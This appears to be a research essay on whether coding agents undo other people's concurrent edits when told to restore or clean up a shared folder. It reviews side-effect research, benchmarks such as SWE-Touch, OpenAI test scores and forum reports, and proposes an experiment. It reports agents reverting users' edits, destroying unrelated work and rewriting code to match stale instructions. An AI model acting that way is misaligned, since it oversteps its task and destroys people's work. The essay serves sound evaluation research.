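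This argument supports learning from the starting state, which is different from restoring it. The 2019 experiments include a grid in which a toy train runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot penalised for deviating from the features of the starting state broke the train immediately to keep it in place. A robot using the inference method let the train run, because the method gave no weight to the train's position, which didn't help explain Alice's past behaviour.

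In another grid, the train needs a fresh battery to keep running. When the robot arrives, the train is running and one battery is already gone, so the method infers that Alice wants the train running. The robot fetches the remaining battery, even though this moves the room further from its starting state. The deviation penalty discourages fetching the battery.

Krakovna and colleagues had expected the inference method to interfere in changing environments, because it also uses the starting state as its baseline. The toy train is a limited counterexample. The train was already moving before the robot arrived, so its motion was part of the past that the method simulated, but a file that a colleague adds at two in the afternoon would not be.

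The plain deviation penalty does better when people have left no evidence of what they want. In another grid, the vase stands far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival is no evidence of what she wants. The deviation penalty protected the vase, but the inference method let the robot break it when given Alice's starting position. In a repository, a similar case might be a configuration file that nobody has had reason to open for a year.

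Even where the argument from evidence holds, it gives no reason to favour the starting state over what people do next. The state at nine o'clock deserves respect because people shaped it, and they keep shaping it after the agent arrives. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the starting state as a choice people made among all the states they could have left behind, and so as a form of feedback, like reward and punishment. In the paper's notation, that choice ends at time 0 only because the robot begins then. If the user had called on the agent at three in the afternoon instead, the colleague's two edits and new file would have been part of the starting state, and the same reasoning would have protected them.

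AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) illustrates the original idea with a house of cards. A visitor knows not to knock it down because somebody has clearly put a lot of effort into it. A visitor who watches somebody build the house has at least as much reason to leave it alone.

A later change is not always strong evidence of what people want. The colleague may have saved something half-finished or deleted something by accident. Shah and colleagues note that the longer a vase has stayed whole, the more reason there is to think that Alice cares about it. Similarly, a file that has survived a year of work is stronger evidence that someone wants it than a file that is three minutes old. But the agent is choosing between keeping the new file and returning to that morning's state, when the file didn't exist. The colleague has just created the file, which is some evidence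 that they want it and no evidence that anybody wants it gone.

A better reason to prefer the starting state is that it is the last one before the agent changed anything. At nine o'clock, everything in the folder came from people or from programs they had started. By the afternoon, the folder also contained the agent's four scratch files, which the agent would keep if it treated everything there as evidence of what people wanted.

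## Does a language model treat such an instruction as a target to be reached?

The agents in the grid experiments interfered because doing so improved their score. A language-model agent told to "leave the folder as you found it" receives no score while it works and no penalty if a file differs at the end. Its behavior depends on how it interprets the instruction.

The prediction from side-effect research therefore also assumes that the agent interprets the instruction as describing a state to bring about, no matter who moved the folder away from that state. This is the target reading. On the limited reading, the instruction covers only what the agent has changed. The words "as you found it" fit both readings. Users have some encouragement to write instructions of this kind, since OpenAI advises people to start with the result they want, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting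 guide tells users to stop overthinking*.

### The housemate's groceries

People who have to leave a shared kitchen as they found it wash their pans and wipe the worktop. If a housemate has put new groceries in the fridge in the meantime, they leave the groceries there, even though the kitchen has changed. They work out which differences matter and who made them, and the person who asked them to clean up relies on them to do this. A designer using the penalty formula has to settle these questions in advance by choosing a deviation measure.

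The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners infer such limits. Speakers leave much unsaid, and listeners fill it in by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative and asking what such a speaker could want. Grice called what they fill in an implicature. A speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction, and this is true of the limit in the kitchen, since "Leave the kitchen as you found it, and that includes throwing out whatever the others bring in" is bizarre but consistent. The limit therefore comes from the listener's reasoning about the speaker, and a listener who doesn't reason that way will miss it.

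A language model may well reason that way, since its training text includes many requests like this and people's sensible responses to them. Researchers who test agents already take the limit for granted when they judge the results. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of harm done by coding agents, has a rubric for deciding whether an outcome lies outside what the user intended. A user's request can reasonably be read to cover deleting temporary files that the agent generated, but deleting unrelated files in `/tmp`, a folder that many programs share, is "unintended excess". Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, argue that because nobody can list every constraint on a computer task, an agent has to infer what the user wants from the instruction, the context and "shared human assumptions".

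This is good evidence of what users mean, but agents don't always infer it. Jones and colleagues built a system that makes small, innocent-looking changes to ordinary computer tasks and refines them until an agent does something harmful. For one model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, it succeeded with up to 72.5% of its starting points for operating-system tasks. In the paper's main example, an agent that was asked to create a restricted account turned on password login for the whole machine. Because the system searches for wordings that fail, the percentage can't be used to estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong. But the result shows that a model that understands English very well can still overstep a limit its user thought was obvious.

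The kitchen comparison also makes the problem look easier than it is. People remember which pans they used, and a bag of groceries doesn't look like a dirty pan. In a project folder, the agent's scratch file and a colleague's new file may both be short Python scripts that Git lists as untracked. An agent that adopts the limited reading could still delete the wrong file.

### Literal models

Developers describe some recent models as literal readers, which counts in favour of the target reading. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that the model "interprets prompts literally and explicitly, particularly at lower effort levels", where effort is a setting for how much work the model puts into an answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* says that OpenAI trained this older model, from 2025, to follow instructions more literally than its predecessors, which inferred intent more liberally. A literal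 reader would miss an implicature, so it would take "as you found it" to require removing the colleague's new file.

Literalness can also protect the colleague's file, however. Anthropic adds that Opus 4.8 does not infer requests that the user didn't make, and nobody asked for that file to be deleted. If the instruction covers only the agent's own changes, such as "delete the temporary files you created", a model that reads it literally has no reason to touch anything else. The makers document the literalness, but it is a rather insecure inference that this would lead a model to treat a cleanup instruction as a target.

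The descriptions also vary between models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, written for a later model, recommends giving the reason for a request because the model tends to do better when it understands the intent. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its current models, gives the example of a ban on ellipses. If the user explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud, the model can generalise from that explanation. A sentence such as "other people are editing this folder today" might similarly make the unstated limit of a cleanup instruction easier to infer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* cautions that the GPT-5 models can struggle with vague or conflicting instructions, especially in standing instruction files.

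*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) provides the closest measurement of agents treating an old description as a target. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention while all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` after the team had moved to `logging`. Such a line is written as a command, but it records how the code looked when somebody wrote it. Two agents then added a feature to each project.

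About 90% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how models learn in training to rank their inputs by authority. The model receives an instruction file as an instruction, but it receives the code as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a web page or file cannot take control of the agent. A colleague's edit also reaches the agent as tool output. If this explanation is right, the model gives the edit little weight compared with a cleanup instruction, and an agent could notice the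 edit and mention it in its final reply but still remove it.

That last step is an inference, because nobody edited the projects during Xu and Wu's runs and the files prescribed coding conventions rather than cleanup. The results also give two reasons to doubt it. First, Claude Code followed the outdated file when it wrote new code but never rewrote old code, so an agent that obeys a line literally doesn't always alter other people's work. Second, the behaviour was easy to change. When Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, giving existing code precedence over documentation, 91% of choices followed the code and the rewriting stopped. In the sushi restaurant, by contrast, a designer would have had to change the baseline or the deviation measure.

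### Other people's edits as apparent mistakes

An agent can undo a colleague's work without treating the instruction as a target to be reached, because its memory of a folder is a snapshot. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a value changes after an agent has seen it. In one task, the agent had to book a clinic appointment, and the clinic's location changed before the agent confirmed the booking. The agent could have checked the original record again at any time.

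Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 attempts when it got no extra information at the confirmation step. It succeeded in 2 when it got a reminder to check and a link to the record, and in 15 when it was shown the new location. In a second task, involving insurance claims, the same model checked again unprompted and succeeded in all 10 attempts. Agents therefore act on outdated memories, but how often depends heavily on the task and on what the screen shows them.

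In a shared folder, an agent's outdated memory of a file can destroy a colleague's work in two ways. An agent that read a file at nine o'clock and writes the whole file back at ten erases any lines that a colleague added in between. It has restored an old state by accident, and would do so even without a cleanup instruction. Alternatively, the agent reads the file again, finds lines it doesn't recognise and concludes that one of its own commands went wrong. It will then remove the lines even if it was told to undo only its own changes, and will think that it is complying. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists the underlying problem as an agent failure in which the agent misses a change in its environment and its beliefs drift away from the actual state.

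An agent that finds an unfamiliar line in a file can reasonably suspect that it wrote the line itself, because it may not know what its earlier commands did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines reports of agents damaging files and concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a tool call does to the files on a disk. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The sample includes only cases where something went wrong, so it doesn't show how often agents miss the effects of their commands in ordinary work.

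Commands that compare files with a saved version make the confusion more likely, since their output doesn't show who made a change. An agent that runs `git status`, removes something, and repeats this until the list is empty is reducing a count of differences, much as the agents in the grids did. The commands' behavior is well documented, but there is much less evidence that they lead agents to mistake other people's edits for their own. *Agent trying to do git diff/git status*, a user's post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, reports that GPT-5.2 ran these commands at the end of nearly every task, then took edits by the user or another agent for unintended changes and tried to revert them. Cursor's staff replied that they had not seen this before and asked for details, and the thread closed without an explanation.

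Anthropic evidently considers such mistakes possible. A sample prompt in its general guide includes an instruction to the agent not to discard unfamiliar files, because they may be work in progress. Another, in the guide for Fable 5, includes a warning that something resembling a known failure may have a different cause.

### What training might teach

Training could also produce the behaviour directly if it rewarded agents for ending with a clean folder. The grading of coding tasks hints at how this might happen. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes a grading program that adds hidden tests to the project after the agent has finished. The program first restores the affected test files from the latest commit, discarding the agent's edits, and deletes any files the agent created where new tests should go. If the tests still can't be added, usually because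 the program couldn't safely remove a leftover file, the agent fails the task.

An agent can therefore fail a task over a stray file, but this is rare because the program does most of the tidying itself. It is speculation that any developer trains models with a grader like this or rewards tidiness.

An agent could also learn, without such a reward, to treat every unfamiliar change as its own mistake. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) observe in *SWE-Touch* that most widely used coding benchmarks give the agent an initial codebase and score the final one, with nobody else working in between. If developers build training tasks the same way, the agent causes every difference from the starting state, so its assumption would be right throughout training. It would first be wrong when a colleague changed something in the same folder. Developers can train against this, as OpenAI did when it taught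 GPT-5.3-Codex not to revert users' edits.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

These explanations predict different things, so an experiment could tell them apart. Each run would start from a small project with a clean worktree. The agent would have to add a feature that takes many steps and is likely to require scratch files. The experimenters would vary three things:

- The cleanup wording is either state-based ("apart from the new feature, leave the folder as you found it"), own-changes ("delete any temporary files that you created") or absent.
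- The concurrent edit is either absent, in a file that the agent has no need to open, or in a separate part of a file that the agent is changing.
- The user either says nothing about the edit or sends one factual message, such as "I've just added a section to `notes.txt`".

Only runs with an edit can include an announcement, so there are 3 × (1 + 2 × 2) = 15 conditions. The runs without an edit show how thoroughly the agent cleans up under each wording when it is alone.

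The edit has to be harmless and irrelevant to the feature, so that finishing the task never requires removing it. It also has to arrive after the agent has seen the file or the folder listing, because an earlier edit would be part of what the agent found. The main result for each condition is

u = (runs in which the edit is gone at the end) / (runs in which the edit was made)

A script can calculate this from the final files. The record of commands shows whether the agent removed something deliberately or overwrote it with an older copy. The experimenters should also count the scratch files the agent deletes, since an agent that never cleans up would get a perfect u of 0. It takes about 75 runs per condition, or 1,125 per model, to distinguish a u of 20% from one of 5% at the 5% significance level with 80% power.

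The table gives the share of edits that each explanation predicts the agent will undo. The first three prediction columns are for unannounced edits.

| Explanation | No cleanup wording | Own-changes wording | State-based wording | After an announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target reading | Low | Low | High | Still high with the state-based wording |
| Limited reading, with authorship clear to the agent | Low | Low | Low | Low |
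| Limited reading, with the edit mistaken for the agent's own | Moderate | High | High | Low |
| Trained habit of ending with a clean folder | High | High | High | High |

The most informative case is an announced edit in an unrelated file under the state-based wording. If the agent removes the edit, confusion can't explain it, because the agent knows who made the edit and the edit isn't in its way. Subtracting the u for the own-changes wording from the u for the state-based wording in this situation removes the effect of any trained habit and leaves the effect of reading the instruction as a target. Edits in the same file are harder to interpret because the agent may overwrite them by accident, but the runs without a cleanup wording show how often that happens.

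A high figure in this case would be stronger evidence for the target reading than a low one would be against it. People who mention they have just edited a file usually imply they want to keep the edit, so even an agent inclined to restore the starting state might take the message as a new instruction.

### The nearest existing studies

No published study appears to have varied all three factors. Xu and Wu varied the wording of an instruction, but nobody edited the project during the run. Kadu and colleagues changed the environment during the run and varied how much the agent learned about the change, but their tasks involved bookings and claims and had no cleanup instruction. Their results suggest that an announcement should state what has changed, since only reminding the agent to check did little good.

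In SWE-Touch, the closest match, Tan and colleagues inserted simulated user edits into the repository while nine models were repairing bugs. In a smaller comparison of four models, they made the same edits with and without a message. They never varied the cleanup wording. More importantly, the main edits were deliberately wrong and conflicted with the repair. Claude Opus 4.8 typically reverted them with `git checkout` or `git stash`. Doing so removed an obstacle to its task, so the reverts don't show that it was trying to restore the starting state.

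Besides announcing an edit, the simulated user told the agent to keep the code and build on it, and became more insistent with each message. In one run, Opus 4.8 took the messages for a prompt injection (text planted to hijack an agent) because they seemed to come from a command's output. It ignored them and wrote its own fix, but left three copies of the user's code in the file. A future experiment would need to send its announcements through a channel that the model recognises as the user's. OpenAI's Codex has such a channel in its "Steer" function, which adds a message to a run already in progress, according to The Decoder.

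Tan and colleagues also tried helpful edits, which took a small step towards the correct repair. Across seven models, these edits changed the share of solved tasks by only 0.1 percentage points on average. But a task counted as solved if the final code passed the tests, so an agent that deleted the user's edit and then wrote an equally good fix would have scored the same as one that kept it.

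## Do agents undo changes that people make while they work?

Coding agents do undo people's changes. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that its Codex models were more prone to destructive actions when they encountered user edits. It did not say how often this happened, but it changed how it trained its next coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and has since published test results for several models. The results are fairly encouraging for ordinary tasks and much less so for tasks that involve reverting or cleaning up.

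### Training with a simulated user

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex by reinforcement learning, with a second model playing a user who made conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent earned a reward if it did not revert those edits during the run. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal, so that the model would check with the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

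In the folder of forty files, this reward gives the agent a reason to leave the colleague's three changes alone, whereas the starting-state penalty encouraged it to undo them. But the reward gives the agent no reason to clean up, because an agent that never reverted anything, not even its own mistakes, would earn it every time.

OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes successive scores of 66%, 76% and 88%, and points out that the last is still 12 points short of a perfect score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes the 76% to GPT-5.2-Codex and the 88% to GPT-5.3-Codex.

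The new reward may not account for all of the 12-point gain. OpenAI changed the training and the prompting together, and GPT-5.3-Codex was also more capable in other ways. OpenAI doesn't describe how much the edits in the test differed from those in training, so some of the gain could come from familiarity with this kind of test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the test in more detail. The model has to complete a task without overwriting user changes and data that OpenAI has "adversarially injected" into the environment. The table shows the scores from both cards, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns come from a separate test of reverting.

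| Model | Avoidance (April card) | Avoidance (July card) | Avoidance with a correct result | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – | – | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – | – | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – | – | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.83 | 0.44 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 0.81 | 0.37 | – | – |
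| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.73 | 0.32 | – | – |

GPT-5.5 has two avoidance scores because OpenAI retests older models, sometimes in newer versions. Gaps of about two points, such as the one between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking, therefore don't mean much.

The drop from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol may be due to a change in prompting. OpenAI tested and released its earlier models with extra prompting that urged caution, and trained the GPT-5.6 models to do without it. OpenAI evidently thought the prompting helped, but it hasn't published scores for the same model with and without the prompting, which would have shown how much difference a few sentences of instruction can make.

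An agent that achieves little can also score well on avoidance alone, since an agent that gives up early overwrites nothing. When OpenAI also required a correct result, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44. In about half of the runs where they left the user's changes intact, they failed the task.

This is reasonably good evidence that models with this training usually leave a user's edits alone. It is a poor guide to how often they do so in everyday use, because OpenAI designed the test to be hard. The results also come from OpenAI's own tests, reported without sample sizes or examples.

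OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports on destructive actions, but by agents working in programs for e-mail, messaging, project management and sales. Their instructions were ambiguous, and the resources were easy to confuse. GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. When the models could also see OpenAI's policy on when to ask for approval, as they can by default for users, neither took any.

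The same GPT-5.6 Sol overwrote changes in 17% of cases in the July test, so these rates depend heavily on the test. Because the description of the workplace tasks doesn't mention anyone else changing the same material, Astra's perfect score isn't evidence of how it treats a colleague's edits.

### When the task is to revert something

The GPT-5.5 card contains the most relevant published figures on cleanup. OpenAI writes that destructive action can be "particularly prevalent" when agents do tasks that lead to deletion, such as reverting files and cleaning up, in workspaces where users or other agents keep making changes. This closely resembles a danger described in side-effect research, although OpenAI doesn't mention baselines.

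OpenAI therefore trained its agents to revert their own changes after long runs while protecting the work of a simulated user. OpenAI calls the user's work "implicit", which suggests that nobody told the agent about it. The card gives two scores for long and difficult runs, perfect reversion and user work preserved, but doesn't define either. Presumably the first is the share of runs in which the agent removed exactly its own changes, and the second is the share in which the user's work survived.

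On that reading, GPT-5.3-Codex preserved the user's work in only 8% of runs when its task was to revert changes. OpenAI had rewarded the model for not reverting user edits, and it had scored 88% for avoiding destructive actions.

The model probably undid the user's changes along with its own. Its score for perfect reversion fell to 0.01, from 0.09 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and its score for preserving the user's work fell from 0.18 to 0.08. The reward might have made the model reluctant to revert anything, but that would explain only the first drop, because a reluctant model would leave the user's work in place.

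GPT-5.5 did much better, scoring 0.52 for perfect reversion and 0.57 for preserving the user's work. The two scores are so close that when it kept the user's work, it must nearly always have reverted its own correctly. It fell short of a perfect reversion in 48% of runs and lost the user's work in 43%. Most of its failures were therefore more serious than leaving a scratch file behind.

The gap between the 88% and the 8% suggests that being asked to revert makes agents destroy other people's work, but the two tests probably differ in other ways too. For example, an agent may mistake the user's changes for its own after a long run. The scores are moderately strong evidence that reverting in a shared workspace is dangerous, but weak evidence about why.

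### Two reports from users

Two forum posts describe agents undoing changes in ordinary use. In *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, posted on OpenAI's developer forum in October 2025, a user complains that if anyone changes, adds or moves files while Codex CLI is working, it restores them to the previous commit as "clean up". The user says this happens every time.

If the report is accurate, the agent was treating the latest commit as its reference state. In the forty-file example, both the user and the colleague would lose their work that way. But the post doesn't include a prompt, a model name or a record of a run, so it is impossible to tell whether the agent had been told to leave the worktree clean, as in OpenAI's codex-1 prompt, or did this unprompted. Neither of the two people who replied confirmed the behaviour. One recommended giving the agent its own branch,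 and the other described a home-made framework for running several bots on the same code.

The other post, *Agent trying to do git diff/git status*, is the complaint on Cursor's forum that GPT-5.2 mistook edits by the user or another agent for unintended changes. This happened even when the agents were working on "completely unrelated pieces" of the repository, so the edits can't have been in the way of the task. The user hadn't seen GPT-5.2 work like this before, in Cursor or in Codex, and assumed that Cursor had changed its prompt. If that guess is right, the behaviour came from the instructions more than from the model.

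The Git commands that the user noticed at the end of each task are not suspicious in themselves. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents and found that the last tool call before an agent's reply is most often a Git or GitHub command, for example to commit or upload its work. The agent in the Cursor post was unusual in what it did with the output.

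These two posts are weak evidence and don't show how often agents undo people's changes, because people complain on forums when an agent destroys their work but rarely post when it doesn't. The posts are still useful because they describe agents undoing edits unrelated to the task, and the best public benchmark includes no such edits.

### SWE-Touch

*Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SWE-Touch. It uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task if its final code passes a set of tests, some of which failed before the repair. Nine models attempted every task three times alone and three times with a simulated user who edited the code.

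The researchers wanted edits that an agent could not ignore, so they first had three models attempt each task and noted which lines the models changed or read in common. A separate agent then wrote a small edit near those lines. These edits averaged seven lines and looked plausible, but were based on a misunderstanding of the problem.

Each edit had to pass a check. Let R be the original code, e the user's edit and p the correct repair, and let V be 1 if the code passes the tests that the repair is meant to fix and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers required

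V(R + p) = 1, V(R + e) = 0, V(R + e + p) = 0

In 150 tasks, the simulated user's edit met three conditions: the correct repair works on the original code, the edit alone does not solve the task, and the correct repair fails when the edit is in place. The third condition is important because it means an agent can't succeed by adding the correct repair and leaving the edit as it is. In 42 more tasks, the correct repair no longer fitted the edited code, and the researchers kept these edits too. In the last eight tasks, the simulated user only sent messages.

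The edit and the user's request to keep it arrived when the agent first read or changed the relevant lines. The program tried to insert the edit twice more later on, so an agent that had removed it could find it back in the file.

The table shows the average share of tasks solved. The last column gives the share of failed runs with edits in which the agent had revised or removed the edit, counting only tasks the model usually solved alone. A dash means the paper's text doesn't give this share.

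| Model | Solved alone | Solved with user edits | Change in points | Failures in which the agent revised or removed the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 | 79.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 | 52.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 | 18.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 | 15.4% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 | 15.9% |
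| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 | 49.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 | – |

Every model scored lower when a user edited the code, by 7.7 points on average. A model's score when working alone poorly predicted how much it would lose. MiniMax M2.7, for example, ranked third alone and eighth with the user's edits. On 50 longer tasks from two other benchmarks, the average losses were smaller, at 4.9 and 3.4 points, but several models solved almost none of the tasks in the second benchmark, so their scores could not fall much.

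The code edits hurt performance more than the messages did. In a smaller comparison of four models, sending the messages without the edit changed the share of solved tasks by between −2 and +3 points, which is within the normal variation between runs. When the user made the edit without announcing it, the share fell for all four models, by between 1 and 9.5 points. Announcing the edit didn't reliably help. MiniMax M2.7 lost 9.5 points when the edit was unannounced and 12 when the user announced it.

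SWE-Touch provides strong evidence that conflicting edits disrupt agents' work. It has more than 5,000 runs with edits, a control in which helpful edits caused almost no loss, and consistent results across all nine models. It is harder to tell from these results whether agents undo other people's work.

### Edits that agents kept and edits that they removed

Tan and colleagues examined the 526 runs that failed with the user's edits even though the same model usually solved the task alone. In 63.3% of them, the user's faulty code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with a different mistake, and in 11.6% it had corrected only part of the problem. The agents most often failed by keeping the user's edit, whereas side-effect research predicts that an agent whose baseline is the starting state would remove it.

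But that figure describes only failures, not agents' behaviour in general. Because of the check on the edits, an agent that keeps the edit is almost certain to fail, while one that removes it has a good chance of success. Kept edits are therefore overrepresented among failures. The 63.3% amounts to about 330 of 5,399 runs.

The paper also reports a sample that includes successes, with ten runs from each model, half of them solved where possible. After the last edit, the agent removed, replaced or worked against the edit in 64 of the 90 runs, and kept or built on it in 25. According to the paper's numbers, agents opposed the edit in 46 of the 47 solved runs and in 18 of the 43 failed ones. Across the whole benchmark, agents solved about two thirds of the tasks with edits. If the sample's proportions hold there, they opposed the edit in roughly four runs out of five. This is a crude estimate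 from a small sample, but it reverses the impression that the 63.3% gives.

Models differed a great deal. GPT 5.5 opposed the last edit in nine of its ten sampled SWE-Touch runs, but it scored 0.90 for leaving user changes alone in OpenAI's test. These results are compatible because OpenAI's test counts overwriting the user's changes as a failure, while an agent can hardly solve a SWE-Touch task without overruling the user. GPT 5.5 seems to remove edits when they stand in the way of the task, rather than follow a fixed habit of keeping or removing them.

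An agent that keeps a person's edit isn't necessarily respecting it. In one of the paper's examples, the agent had to make Django, a framework for building websites, save a renamed record to the right database. The simulated user added a check that stopped the function early for every database except the default one. GLM 5.1 left the check alone and put the correct fix a few lines below it, so the function never reached the fix for the other databases, where it was needed. On the same task, Qwen3-Coder did notice the check but described it as "already" there, apparently mistaking the edit for part of the original code.

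GPT 5.5 behaved differently in a task from Astropy, an astronomy library. After the user's first message, it said it would look at the diff so it could build on the user's edits "without accidentally reverting anything". It kept the edit and failed the task. By the benchmark's standard this is a mistake, but most people would want this behaviour from an agent in a folder they share.

GPT 5.5 also labeled the edits as kept or removed, although it had written them and was one of the models tested. It didn't know which model it was judging. Two separate passes by GPT 5.5 agreed on the main type of failure in 93.9% of cases, but that doesn't rule out a bias shared by both passes.

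### What this means for the prediction

SWE-Touch neither supports nor refutes the prediction that a restore instruction leads agents to undo other people's work, because it asked agents to fix a bug and never told them to restore anything. The user also announced each edit and asked the agent to keep it, which gave the agent a reason to leave it alone that a colleague's silent change would not. The edits that agents did remove aren't evidence for the prediction, because every edit interfered with the task, which gave agents another reason to remove it.

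The results count against the simpler idea that agents have learned to remove any change they didn't make. MiniMax M2.7, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro revised or removed the user's edit in fewer than a fifth of their examined failures. These figures cover only failures, so they understate how often the models removed edits, but a strong habit of restoring the code to its earlier state would have shown up in the failures too.

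The examples also suggest that the prediction assumes the agent will notice the change. In the grid experiments, the program that calculates the penalty has perfect information about the starting state, so it detects every difference, but a language-model agent can miss one. If it mistakes a colleague's new lines for part of the original code, as Qwen3-Coder seems to have done, it won't deliberately undo them, but it could still remove them by accident because it has no reason to be careful with them.

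### How often people edit alongside an agent

This matters more if people often change files while an agent is working. Tan and colleagues found that 59.0% of sessions in the SWE-chat data contained repository changes attributed to the user. They take this as evidence that code edits, like messages, are an important way for users to interact with agents.

The 59.0% figure in the SWE-Touch paper probably doesn't measure concurrent changes. Baumann and colleagues determine who wrote each line at the time of a commit. In a later release of their data, people wrote all the committed code in 25.0% of sessions, and people and agents both contributed in 33.9%, for a total of 58.9%. The 59.0% therefore seems to count sessions in which a person wrote at least some of the committed code. The person may have written it before the agent started, between requests or after the agent finished.

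In many sessions, people have little time to make edits while the agent is working. Half of all turns in Claude Code, measured from the user's request to the agent's reply, last about 20 seconds or less, and nine out of ten last less than a minute and a half. But one in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or longer. Baumann and colleagues mention people and agents changing the same file simultaneously, but only as something that can confuse their record of who wrote what, and they don't count how often it happens.

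An edit made between two turns can cause the same trouble as one made while the agent is working, because the agent's memory of the file is out of date either way. A user who asks for a cleanup at the end of a long session will expect the agent to keep all the changes the user made along the way. If the agent takes "the state you found" to mean the state at the start of the session, it could undo all of them.

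Before committing code, people in the SWE-chat data also deleted about 30% of the lines that agents had produced. An agent that puts those lines back undoes a person's decision, even though it only adds code. Checking only whether the user's lines are still there would miss this.

The sample is limited to developers who work in public repositories and chose to record their sessions with a particular tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own repository. Company teams, with several people and agents in one codebase, could well have more overlapping work. The 59.0% figure is good evidence that people and agents often contribute to the same project, but poor evidence of how often they edit it at the same time.

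### The missing comparison

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the instruction's wording. The agents in SWE-Touch weren't told to clean up or restore anything. The two forum users didn't publish their prompts. In its reversion test, OpenAI asked agents to undo work in a workspace that contained a user's changes, but it hasn't published the request or a comparison with another phrasing.

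An experiment that varies only the wording of the instruction would measure the effect of that wording. OpenAI already has long runs that include unannounced user work, and it scores whether that work survives. It could run those tasks once with "restore the original state" and once with "undo only the changes you made", and publish both scores.

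## Which wordings make an agent answer only for its own changes?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published instructions meant to keep an agent from undoing other people's work. Neither has published a comparison of wordings, but a reader can work out what an agent would have to do to obey each one. Some require cleanup, such as deleting temporary files, but that alone doesn't protect the rest of the folder. Others only forbid damage, such as reverting a user's edits, so an agent can obey them and still leave its own clutter behind.

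### A prompt that expects a dirty worktree

In May 2025 OpenAI told codex-1 to leave its worktree clean, but by September it was telling a newer model that it "may be in a dirty git worktree". The full prompt, published in OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025), is for an agent running in a terminal on the user's own computer. Its main rule is "NEVER revert existing changes you did not make unless explicitly requested", and it explains that the user made those changes.

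If the changes are in files the agent has recently touched, it should read them carefully and work with them. If they are in unrelated files, it should ignore them. But if it notices unexpected changes while working, it must "STOP IMMEDIATELY and ask the user how they would like to proceed."

In the folder of forty files, the user's earlier edit is an existing change, so the agent leaves it alone and carries on. The colleague's three changes are harder to classify. The agent should ignore them because they are in unrelated files, but it should also stop because they appear unexpectedly during the work. An agent that stops for every unexpected change could interrupt the user three times in an afternoon about files it didn't need to open.

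The exception for explicit requests is a weak point because a user who writes "restore the original state" has arguably requested a reversal. An agent that treats that state as its target could then undo the colleague's work without breaking the rule. The stated reason is also wrong for a shared folder, where a colleague, a second agent or an automatic formatter may have made the change, in which case the agent would be asking a user who doesn't know the answer.

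The prompt's only cleanup instruction applies when the agent may never ask for approval to run commands. In that mode, the agent may add tests and scripts to check its work, and should "remove them before yielding." The instruction covers only files the agent added. For the other modes, the prompt has no instruction to delete the agent's four scratch files. One of those modes requires approval before an `rm` that the user didn't ask for, so the agent would have to interrupt the user to delete its own files.

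### Fewer reasons to stop

OpenAI later added two bans. Tech Dev Notes' *prompts/gpt_5_codex_prompt.md*, a copy of the prompt from a 2026 release of Codex CLI, forbids the agent to amend a commit unless the user explicitly asks. It also forbids destructive commands such as `git reset --hard` and `git checkout --` unless the user requests or approves them. An agent can recognise a forbidden command without working out who made each change. (SWE-agent's cleanup message recommends `git checkout --`, so an agent that received both texts would have to decide whether the message counts as a request.)

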